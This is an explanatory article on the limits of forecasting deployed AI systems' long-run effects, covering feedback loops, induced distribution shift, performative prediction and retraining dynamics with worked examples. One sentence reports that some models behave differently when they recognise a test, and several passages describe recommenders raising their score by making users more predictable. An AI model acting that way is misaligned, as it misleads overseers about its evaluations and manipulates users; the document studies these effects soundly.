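# Limits to forecasting the long-run effects of deployed AI systems

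## What changes after a system is deployed

If a navigation app recommends the quickest road to many drivers at once and enough of them take it, the road fills and is no longer the quickest. The travel times were accurate when the app collected them, but the recommendation made them out of date. Many AI systems have a similar effect once they are deployed. Banks, hospitals, police forces, social media companies and chatbot developers act on the outputs of systems built from past records, and those actions change the people and records that the systems later depend on. Researchers who study the long-run effects of deployed AI try to determine how much of this change anyone can foresee.

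In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, *Human-AI coevolution*, 2025). In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the general pattern in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used real recommendations from four commercial providers and raised the share of drivers who followed them from none to all, in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic, full adoption reduced the number of road segments carrying any cars by 4 to 14%, depending on the city and the service. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at first, but in Rome they rose again for several services past a certain level of adoption, and for one service they reached 9% above the level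 with no app. Emissions followed the same pattern even for a service that optimised each route for fuel use.

Each route in that simulation was reasonable advice for a single driver, but harm resulted when many drivers got it. The recommendations were based on typical traffic for the hour and did not change as the simulated roads filled. Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that this led them to underestimate the effect. They may be right, though an app that detects the jam could also spread drivers out again.

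### The system, its users and its records

The systems discussed here are optimised, meaning that someone trained or tuned them to score well on some measure. The measure might be predicted travel time, clicks, loan repayments or users' ratings of a chatbot's answers.

After a system is released, its developers may retrain it on newer data, replace it with a new version, or give it a memory of earlier conversations. Its users may come to trust it, tire of it, learn to game it, or lose a skill they no longer practise, as pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose some of their flying skill. The records or surroundings that supply the system's input can also change. For example, when a borrower repays a loan, the credit score that the lender's model will use next time goes up.

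Only some of the changes after deployment alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Retraining changes the weights, and a new version usually has new ones. But a chatbot that stores notes about a user can answer the same question differently in March and in June with the same weights. Users and records can also change while the weights stay the same, so freezing the weights prevents few of these changes.

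A small model shows how much can happen around a frozen system. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe a viewer whose attention span x fades by half at each step and recovers with the quality q of the recommended video:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + q

Watch time each day is quality, q, times the viewer's attention span, x. Suppose quality stays at 1 and attention span starts at 4. Watch time is then 4 on the first day, 3 on the second and 2.5 on the third, and it eventually settles at 2. A one-day test would measure twice the watch time that the same system gets in the long run.

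The videos a recommender shows influence the viewer. Once the recommender uses the viewer's watch time to choose the next video, this creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter the inputs, data or reactions that shape its later outputs.

### Shift from outside and shift from within

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. Much of it has causes outside the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads.

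The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger outside change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a change in the mix of patients as a possible cause. Slower drift can also affect performance. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a sepsis model built on patients from 2008–2010 and applied to 100 intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. Compared with its performance in its own period, the model misses one more of the 11 patients who have sepsis and raises seven more false alarms among the 89 who do not.

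Induced shift is distribution shift that the deployed system itself causes. Krueger and colleagues, who coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for it, stress that it can be good or bad. A working collision alarm, for example, shifts the data by reducing collisions, which is its purpose. They worry more about a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

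After deployment, the data can shift in two ways. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. In a concept shift, that relation changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both. A triage system may cause a covariate shift by changing which patients arrive and when, although a given set of symptoms still indicates the same illness. A model that flags patients likely to return after discharge may cause a concept shift by prompting follow-up care that keeps them at home, so the same patient record is no longer associated with the same outcome.

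The evidence available to a forecaster depends on the source of a shift. Some shifts, such as those caused by winter or an ageing population, happen with or without the system, and anyone can study their history before release. Induced shift has no history before the system is in use, except by analogy with similar systems, and its size depends on how many people adopt the system and what they do with its outputs. After release both kinds occur at once, so a hospital that sees its alerts double cannot tell from the count alone which kind caused the increase.

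### What a test before release measures

A pre-release test measures how one version of a system scores on a set of cases under chosen conditions. Using that score to predict performance in real use requires assuming that the test data resemble the data the system will encounter. Statisticians often make the stricter assumption that all cases, during the test and afterwards, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

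*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the assumption that the world is indifferent to what a system does and that the period of use will continue the past. This assumption also treats other people and algorithms as patterns to predict, although they will respond to the system. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the train-test-deploy gap. It is a position paper, and its conclusion about superintelligence goes well beyond this point, but the description also fits ordinary systems. A job market or a readership, unlike a benchmark, changes in response to the system.

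Test data can differ from the conditions of use even before the system has influenced anything. The Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that this figure dropped to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The records contained traces of the doctors' suspicion, and an alert that depends on those traces does well in testing but comes too late to be of much use on the ward.

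Automated laboratory tests often overestimate how useful general-purpose AI systems are in changing, real-world settings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It cites a coding agent whose working code still needed considerable human repair before a real project could use it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports state the version of the system, the environment and the assumptions that link test behaviour to risk. This would let readers see which assumption failed, though it would not close the gap between test results and real-world performance.

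Such tests are still useful. A navigation app's test results, for example, are probably a fairly good guide to how it will perform on its first morning. They become a less certain guide as time passes and more people use the app, and these later effects have been studied less. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST, draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and a review of 87 papers. It lists research on feedback loops between people and AI as insufficient, and the cost of tracking systems over long periods as a barrier.

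Optimised systems carry an additional risk, known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks adopted monetary statistics as targets and the statistics became unreliable. The popular wording dates from 1997 (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). Training deliberately makes a measure the target, so a high score may partly reflect differences between the measure and the real goal.

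Optimizing a measure in place of a goal does more harm in some cases than in others. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat the discrepancy between measure and goal as a random quantity and study how often it takes extreme values. They construct an example in which optimizing the measure too far does harm. In that example the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are not especially rare, but the goal is not heavy-tailed. Goodhart's law is better read as a warning that optimizing a measure can do harm than as a prediction that it will do so for every measure.

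### Kinds of feedback loop

Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict. They sort the resulting feedback loops by what a system's output alters, following a scheme from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023).

| Loop | What the output alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
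| Sampling | Who turns up | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so new training data come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from applicants who got a loan |
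| Outcome | The event the model predicts | A high interest rate, set because of a predicted default, makes default more likely |
| Adversarial | The behaviour of people who want a better decision | An applicant opens extra credit lines to improve a score |

The last row overlaps with the others because a strategic applicant changes either the facts or only the record of them. All the loops in the table can occur at once in lending.

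Loops also differ in direction. Fybish and Susnjak call a loop self-fulfilling when decisions based on a prediction help to cause the predicted outcome. For example, a model forecasts death, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In a self-negating loop, the decisions prevent the outcome, as when a model predicts that a discharged patient will be readmitted and follow-up care keeps the patient at home. Retraining on the results would push the first model towards overestimating risk and the second towards underestimating it.

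Pagan and colleagues point out that a self-reinforcing loop can level off when it hits a limit and a balancing loop can swing back and forth, so the type of loop does not determine whether a system settles down. They ask whether the whole process converges, and in their simulations it often does. In one, users leave a platform when it does not recommend an item to them, and newcomers are more likely to belong to whichever group is already larger. Two groups of 496 and 504 users become groups of 911 and 89 after 10,000 steps, and stay at those sizes. In another simulation, the platform at first underestimates one group's interests, and the loop removes the error as clicks come in.

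The first of those end states is bad and the second is good, but a person who knew the rules could have forecast both. There is a stronger result of this kind for traffic. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models drivers between one origin and one destination, some of whom follow an app that updates in real time. The paper proves that the flows reach the same equilibrium from any starting point. That equilibrium is entirely predictable within the model, even though it can leave part of the traffic stuck at the origin.

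Real platforms are harder to forecast because the forecaster isn't given the rules. Pedreschi and colleagues use the term human-AI coevolution for the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Users' choices become training data, which shapes the recommendations that influence their next choices. Librarians and advertisers influenced choices too, but recommenders reach far more people, adapt faster and record everything. Yet outside researchers usually see what users chose but not what the platform had recommended beforehand, and they don't know how often it retrains. Pedreschi and colleagues conclude that little is known about the quantities that govern such systems or how to make predictions for them.

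Trivedi and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They describe the adaptations of people, institutions and other algorithms as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". For example, we can expect job applicants to rewrite their CVs for a screening program, even if we don't know which words they will pick.

### What a forecast has to get right

How well people can forecast the effects of a deployed AI system depends on the effect, the horizon (how far ahead the forecast extends), and the evidence. That evidence might be a pre-release test, a simulation, the record of a similar system, or an experiment on live users. Evidence that is good enough for a forecast of next week may not help with a forecast of next year.

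One reason forecasts fail is that the forecaster does not know the mechanism. In the example of the viewer with the fading attention span, someone who has never thought about attention span will project the first day's watch time of 4 forward indefinitely. Watching viewers for longer or asking them why they stopped would help, but more data from the first day would not.

A second forecaster knows that attention carries over from day to day but has to guess how much. If half of it carries over, watch time falls from 4 to 2. If 80% carries over, watch time rises from 4 towards 5. A forecaster who doesn't know how strong an effect is may therefore not know its direction either. Measuring watch time can settle the question if the measurement lasts long enough. On the second day, watch time is 3 in the first case and 4.2 in the second, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. By the eleventh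 day, the figures are about 2 and 4.9.

Outcomes can also vary when the mechanism and its strength are both known. Dean and colleagues' general framework includes a disturbance term for whatever the model leaves unexplained. If the viewer's attention span receives a random shock each day, and half of each day's attention carries over to the next, the spread settles at about 1.15 times the size of a typical shock. Forecasts for a particular day will be wrong, but the typical error will stay about the same size, and the long-run average will remain predictable.

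Other processes are path-dependent, meaning that early, partly accidental events affect where they end up. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a social system often has several possible stable states, and that the timing, scale or interface of a launch may determine which one it reaches. Habit and infrastructure then make that state hard to leave. In chaotic systems, by contrast, small differences keep growing. Better knowledge of the rules governing a path-dependent process can narrow the list of possible outcomes, but it will not identify a single one. Where researchers can run the same process many times from the same start, they can count how often each outcome occurs.

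## A model retrained on data it has influenced

A lender that retrains its credit model every few months trains it on loans that an earlier version approved and priced. Some borrowers defaulted partly because that version's predictions had raised their interest rates. The new data contain the defaults but not their causes, so the next model treats every default as evidence about the borrower.

Retraining on recent data is a common response to distribution shift, whatever the cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what retraining leads to when the model itself causes the shift. Its mathematical framework, which much later work uses, gives exact long-run forecasts in simple cases.

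### The distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, or weights, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arise when someone deploys the model, where each case has a description and an outcome. The function D is called the distribution map. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. In performative prediction it varies, and the developer usually doesn't know how. Deploying a model and collecting data gives the developer the value of D for that model.

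A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on case z. The model under evaluation may differ from the model that produced the data, so it helps to keep them apart:

R(θ, φ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(φ)

In words, R(θ, φ) is the loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk of a model is its loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = R(θ, θ)

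This is the loss that a developer would measure some time after release. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

θₒ minimises R(θ, θ) over all θ

Here each candidate faces its own data. A model θₛ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θₛ minimises R(θ, θₛ) over all θ

Here every candidate faces the same data, those of the deployed model. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

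θₜ₊₁ minimises R(θ, θₜ) over all θ

If retraining ever returns the model that is already in use, that model is stable.

The framework assumes that the map's output depends only on the current model, so a model produces the same data whether a company deploys it first or fifth. The viewer with the fading attention span doesn't fit this assumption, because their watch time depends on past videos as well as the current one. The basic framework also omits outside causes of shift, such as winters and pandemics. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds them, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set how much of the shift they cause.

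### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each coin carries a mark X, which is +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability

½ + μX + εθX

The number μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared difference between this probability and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

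With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time before deployment, so ordinary learning gives θ = 0.20. Once that model is in use, they land heads 74% of the time, because the forecast adds 0.2 × 0.20 to their bias. Retraining on the new results gives θ = 0.24, the next round gives 0.248, and the sequence settles at 0.25. At that value, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often the coins land heads.

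The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333, so the stable model does not minimize it.

| Model | θ | Predicted heads, coins marked +1 | Actual heads after deployment | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are too extreme. It predicts 83% heads, but the coins land heads 77% of the time, and this error reduces its accuracy somewhat. However, the extreme predictions also make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which improves accuracy by more than the error reduces it.

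A developer who has only data from the stable model cannot discover this. On those data, the model with θ = 0.333 has a loss of 0.194, against 0.1875 for the stable model, and more coin flips would only make the developer more certain that it is worse. Its advantage appears after deployment, when the coins change. Routine retraining would then undo the advantage, because the next models after 0.333 are 0.267 and 0.253, and the sequence returns to 0.25.

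*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable point to an echo chamber. It splits a model's performative risk into learning, which means fitting the data as they are, and steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. In the coin example, going from 0.25 to 0.333 raises the learning part of the risk by 0.007 and lowers the steering part by 0.011.

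The performatively optimal model of people may be the one that makes them most predictable, which is a concern in a way that it isn't for coins. Krueger and colleagues had this worry about recommenders scored on predicting clicks. "Optimal" here refers only to the loss, so users may be better off if a developer fails to reach the optimum.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. The developer collects data under the deployed model, retrains, and sees whether any other model does better on that data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that to certify an optimum, the developer would have to know how every other possible model would do on the data that would result from deploying it.

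### When retraining settles

Each retraining in the coin example replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. The distance to the stable point therefore shrinks to a fifth of its previous size each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues proved that something similar happens whenever

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

Sensitivity limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures that movement as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of soil. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change. Curvature is the least that the loss bends upward around the best model, and a loss with some minimum curvature everywhere is called strongly convex.

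The condition works because it makes each retraining bring any two models closer together. Suppose two copies of the process start from models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most sensitivity × d. At the first copy's best model on its new data, where its loss is flat, the second copy's loss therefore has a slope of at most smoothness × sensitivity × d. The loss bends upward at least as sharply as the curvature, so the second copy's best model is at most that slope divided by the curvature away from the first's. If the combined ratio is 0.5, the copies are at most half as far apart after one retraining and a quarter as far after two. A process that always shrinks distances by at least a fixed factor like this is called a contraction, and it converges to a single stable point from any start.

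The condition makes forecasting easier because the long-run outcome does not depend on early accidents. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable point then lies near every optimal one, provided the loss does not change too fast with the data. The gap is proportional to sensitivity divided by curvature.

They also showed that none of the assumptions is dispensable:

- Without strong convexity, take a loss that is a straight line in θ, with θ limited to the range from −1 to 1. Retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the model's influence on the data.
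- Without smoothness, a loss with a sharp kink can have the same effect. In their example with a sensitivity of 0.1, the model alternates between 2 and −5.
- If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining can run away. When the outcome is 1 + 1.5θ, for instance, nearly every starting model leads to predictions that grow without limit.
- Without any bound on sensitivity, there may be no stable point. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and is as wrong as possible every time, while a constant prediction of ½ would have a quarter of the loss.

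Jumps like the one in the last example occur in practice. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a patient is treated, and so sharply change that patient's chance of falling ill. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) use this to argue that the assumption of weak and smooth influence is "patently false in practice".

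A small change in the model can abruptly change the decision about one patient by moving that patient's risk score across the cutoff. But if the risks of a hospital's patients are spread evenly around the cutoff, the change moves only a few of them across it, and the data as a whole may shift smoothly. The objection that cutoffs make the data jump therefore seems too strong as a general claim, though it has more force where many patients have nearly the same score.

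The condition is also stricter than necessary, since retraining can settle without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using real credit records of 18,357 people, and assumed that applicants would adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. Only the weakest response simulated, with a sensitivity of 0.01, met the condition for full retraining, but retraining also settled under at least one stronger response.

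A real lender has a further difficulty because it observes repayment only from the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on those cases alone can undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that computing a stable model can be intractable when the model strongly influences its data. However, Farina and Perdomo describe random mixtures of models that are always stable.

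### A stable signal plus feedback

The convergence condition covers weak influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when influence is strong but part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model at all. His example is a video platform that gives more prominent places to videos with high predicted watch time. Actual watch time then depends partly on the quality of the video and partly on the prediction. Hardt calls the part that is independent of the model the stable signal. If s is the stable signal and fₜ is the prediction now in use, the next prediction is

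fₜ₊₁ = s + βfₜ

The feedback strength β is how much the outcome changes when the deployed prediction changes by one unit. The coin follows the same rule, with the signal and feedback strength both equal to 0.2.

Suppose the signal s and the first prediction are both 1 minute. With β = 0.5, successive predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2. In general, they approach s/(1 − β) if β is between −1 and 1. A negative β describes a self-negating prediction, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicted would be clear. With β = −0.5, the predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and they approach 0.667, alternating above and below it.

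With β = 1.2, the predictions are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, reaching about 32 after ten retrainings. The formula for the stable point gives −5, which is impossible for a watch time, and retraining moves the predictions away from it. Nobody watches a video for an unlimited time, so the straight-line rule must eventually break down. In such a case, we can forecast that growth will continue until something outside the model stops it, but we cannot use the model to forecast when that will happen.

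Regularisation can stop the growth. In this setting it means adding a penalty, of strength δ, for large predictions. The rule becomes

fₜ₊₁ = (s + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

Predictions now settle whenever the size of β is below 1 + δ. With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, successive predictions are 1, 1.1, 1.16 and 1.196, and they eventually settle at 1.25. Actual watch time at that point is 1 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.5 minutes, twice the prediction, and further retraining does not correct the error.

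For a platform that only needs to rank videos, the error may not matter. A second video with a signal of 2 would settle at 2.5, still twice the first, so the order would be correct. Hardt's general result is that suitably regularised retraining finds the direction of the stable signal, though not its size. In his example, clicks depend 90% on an item's position and 10% on its quality, and he concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality.

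Retraining can take a long time to reduce the error. At a feedback strength of 0.9, it takes 44 retrainings to reduce an initial error to a hundredth of its size. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year, in which case 44 retrainings would take more than a year.

The other is that the feedback must be equally strong for every item. Hardt also works out the case where its strength differs between items, and finds that the order can change. A video with a signal of 1 and a β of 0.9 settles at 10, while a better video with a signal of 2 and a β of 0.5 settles at 4. This could easily happen if prominent placement helps a video with a striking thumbnail more than one with a plain thumbnail.

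### Estimating the feedback strength

Hardt shows that a developer can calculate β from two successive retrainings, without waiting for the predictions to settle. Each change in the prediction is β times the previous change. For the predictions 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the changes are 0.5 and 0.25, so β is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The signal is then 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the long-run prediction is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

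With regularisation, the developer multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ to get the feedback strength. The sequence 1, 1.1, 1.16 gives a ratio of 0.6, so with δ = 1 the feedback strength is 1.2. The developer can therefore learn from a stable, regularised system that it would run away without the penalty.

If the rule holds exactly, three numbers are enough to predict a great deal. With real measurements, the usefulness of the forecast depends heavily on how strong the feedback is. For example, two platforms might both have a stable signal of 1 and a starting prediction of 1, but one has β = 0.90 and the other has β = 0.95.

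| Retrainings | Prediction with β = 0.90 | Prediction with β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 4.69 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 6.86 | 8.62 |
| 25 | 9.35 | 14.73 |
| Long run | 10 | 20 |

After one retraining, the platforms differ by less than 3%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. In the long run, one platform's figure is double the other's. A forecast for the next version of the model would be accurate in either case, but a forecast for three years ahead could be wrong by a factor of two.

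The long-run forecast is still sensitive to small measurement errors when β is estimated from two retrainings. At β = 0.90, the first three predictions are 1, 1.90 and 2.71, and the long-run forecast is 10. If the developer measures the third prediction as 2.755, an error of under 2%, the estimate of β becomes 0.95 and the long-run forecast rises to 19.

When feedback is weak, the same uncertainty hardly matters. Feedback strengths of 0.10 and 0.15 lead to long-run values of 1.11 and 1.18. The long-run value is the signal multiplied by 1/(1 − β), where β is the feedback strength, and this multiplier changes slowly when β is small and very fast as β approaches 1. Long-range forecasts are therefore realistic for many systems with weak feedback. When feedback is strong, a developer can observe the system for longer. The two platforms are clearly distinguishable after 25 retrainings, but by then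 users have already experienced most of the effect.

### When the feedback or the signal changes

Hardt also lets s and β, fixed until now, vary from round to round, because tastes change and people may respond differently to a system once they are used to it. One favourable result still holds: as long as the size of β stays below 1 + δ by some margin, the influence of the starting model fades at a steady rate, even if s and β never settle. Two platforms that launch with very different models but face the same users will therefore end up making nearly the same predictions.

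The values that predictions converge to may keep changing, however. If the signal and the feedback repeat in a yearly cycle, the predictions also settle into a cycle. If the signal and the feedback change arbitrarily, there may be no single stable point to forecast. Forecasting next year's value then also requires forecasting those outside changes.

The method for estimating β also fails when the signal changes. Suppose the true β is 0.5 and the signal rises from 1 to 1.1 between two retrainings, perhaps because the videos got slightly better. The predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.85. The ratio of successive changes is 0.7, so the developer would forecast a long-run value of 2.67, when the correct value for the new signal is 2.2. The developer would mistake part of an outside change for feedback. The hospital that sees its alerts double has the same problem, and a longer series from a single deployment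 won't solve it without some assumption about how the signal and the feedback evolve.

### Confidence intervals under feedback

Even with a fixed map, a developer retrains on a finite sample, so each model contains some random error. Ordinarily the error in one model has no bearing on the next sample. Under feedback it does, because a slightly wrong model produces slightly different data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how these errors build up. For a model with a single parameter, their result is

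Vₜ₊₁ = b²Vₜ + σ²

V is the sample size times the variance of the model's error, σ² is the part of V that comes from the latest sample, and b is how far the retrained model moves when the deployed model moves by one unit. In Hardt's model without regularisation, b equals β. If b and σ² stay constant, V settles at σ²/(1 − b²). A correct interval is then about 1.2 times as wide as the usual one at b = 0.57 and 2.3 times as wide at b = 0.9.

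Gao and colleagues tested this on a simulated lending market in which high interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers more than high-risk ones. They ran the simulation 10,000 times and counted how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the stable model.

| How the interval was made | Weak feedback (b about 0.01) | Strong feedback (b about 0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| From the first retraining alone | 82% | 4% |
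| After repeated retraining, ignoring earlier errors | 95% | 92% |
| After repeated retraining, including earlier errors | 95% | 97% |

The intervals contained the stable model only 4% of the time because they were built to estimate the ideal result of the first retraining. They contained that result 95% of the time, as they should. The stable model was different, and with 10,000 borrowers per round the intervals were usually too narrow to include it. Reading such an interval as a long-run forecast therefore gives a precise but wrong answer, and a larger sample would only have made the interval narrower.

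Including earlier errors mattered less than retraining repeatedly, and made little difference in two further experiments. The first used data on students encouraged to see ability as something they could develop. The second trained a program to choose between a fast and a slow mode of a language model, using the winning answers from its own earlier choices. b was about 0.13 in the first and 0.07 in the second. A simulator supplied the students' responses, so these values are hardly evidence that feedback is weak in real schools.

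Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of feedback is generally unknown in applications. They estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the resulting data, which requires extra deployments that a company may not be able to make. In the strong-feedback simulation, their estimate was typically off by 0.03 from a true value of 0.57, which is accurate enough for a useful long-run forecast. The same error around a true value of 0.9 would put Hardt's long-run multiplier anywhere between about 7.5 and 15.

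## Whether a forecast can be right when it changes the outcome

Retraining sometimes settles on a model whose predictions match the outcomes they help to cause. Long before machine learning, economists asked whether any public forecast could do this. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts could not. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tell it, he reasoned that people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their actions would change the outcome. He thought this problem set social forecasts apart from forecasts of natural events, and that economic theory and statistics alone could not overcome it.

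Morgenstern worried about forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. The rumour was false when it began, but anyone who compared it with the outcome would count it as a correct forecast.

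### The replies of 1954

Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern in 1954 with a paper on election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied the same year with a paper on prices. They distinguished a private prediction, which does not affect events, from a public one, which can, and asked when a public prediction will still come true.

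Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome after people respond to it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, so R(p) − p is zero or positive. If the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so R(p) − p is zero or negative. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, this difference cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so at least one forecast comes true.

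Suppose every patient in a group has a 30% risk of a complication without treatment, and treatment halves the risk to 15%. Doctors see a forecast of the risk and decide whom to treat. They treat nobody at a forecast of 10%, everybody at 30%, and a steadily rising share in between. A forecast of 21.4% is then correct, because doctors respond to it by treating 57% of the patients, and 21.4% of the whole group have the complication.

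The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but does not show how to find one. Retraining works in this case because each round reduces the error to three quarters of its previous size. Suppose instead that the share of patients doctors treat rises from none at a forecast of 19% to all at a forecast of 21%. The correct forecast is now 20.3%, but retraining moves away from it. If the first forecast is 20.4%, the next ones are 19.5%, 26.25%, 15% and 30%, and they then alternate between 15% and 30%.

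A developer could still find the correct forecast by publishing one, checking whether the outcome was higher or lower than forecast, and halving the range of possible forecasts each time. Ten trials would narrow that range from 100 percentage points to about 0.1, but each trial would involve real patients.

Grunberg and Modigliani's work helped start the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's forecasts match the economy that results from them. Morgenstern had already objected to a similar assumption, perfect foresight, in a 1935 article that *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates in part. He pointed out that people with perfect foresight would have to know how everyone's actions affect prices, and how their own future behaviour would affect other people's. Proving that a correct forecast exists does not give anyone this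 knowledge.

In 1976 Robert Lucas made a related criticism of the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Economists had estimated these models from behaviour under past policies, and people might behave differently under a new one. A hospital would have the same problem if it estimated R from doctors' responses to an old risk score and then introduced a new score that the doctors trusted more.

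### A cutoff at 20%

Suppose doctors treat every patient whose forecast is 20% or more, and nobody else. R drops from 30% to 15% at the cutoff, so no forecast is right. A developer who starts with records of untreated patients forecasts 30%. Doctors then treat everyone, 15% have the complication, and the retrained model forecasts 15%. Doctors then treat nobody, 30% have the complication, and the next model forecasts 30% again. The forecasts keep alternating, and each is wrong by 15 percentage points.

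Only patients with an untreated risk from 20% up to just under 40% have no correct forecast. If a patient's untreated risk is 12%, a forecast of 12% is right, because doctors won't treat. A patient with an untreated risk of 50% will be treated if the forecast is 25%, and that forecast is right because treatment halves the risk. The harm done by a cutoff therefore depends partly on how many patients have an untreated risk in the range with no correct forecast.

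For the patients at 30%, the developer can make forecasts and outcomes agree on average by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose a random two thirds of these patients get a forecast of 20.1% and the rest get 19.9%. Out of 300 patients, doctors treat the 200 with the higher forecast, and 30 of them have the complication. Another 30 of the 100 untreated patients have it. The overall rate is therefore 60 out of 300, or 20%, almost exactly the average forecast. The higher forecasts are about 5 points too high and the lower ones about 10 points too low, so the errors cancel when twice as many patients get the higher forecast.

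The table uses the same squared loss as the coin example.

| Forecast | Patients treated | Complications per 300 patients | Average error of the forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15% | None | 90 | 15 points too low | 0.233 |
| Always 30% | All | 45 | 15 points too high | 0.150 |
| Always 20% | All | 45 | 5 points too high | 0.130 |
| Random, 19.9% or 20.1% | Two thirds | 60 | Almost none | 0.160 |

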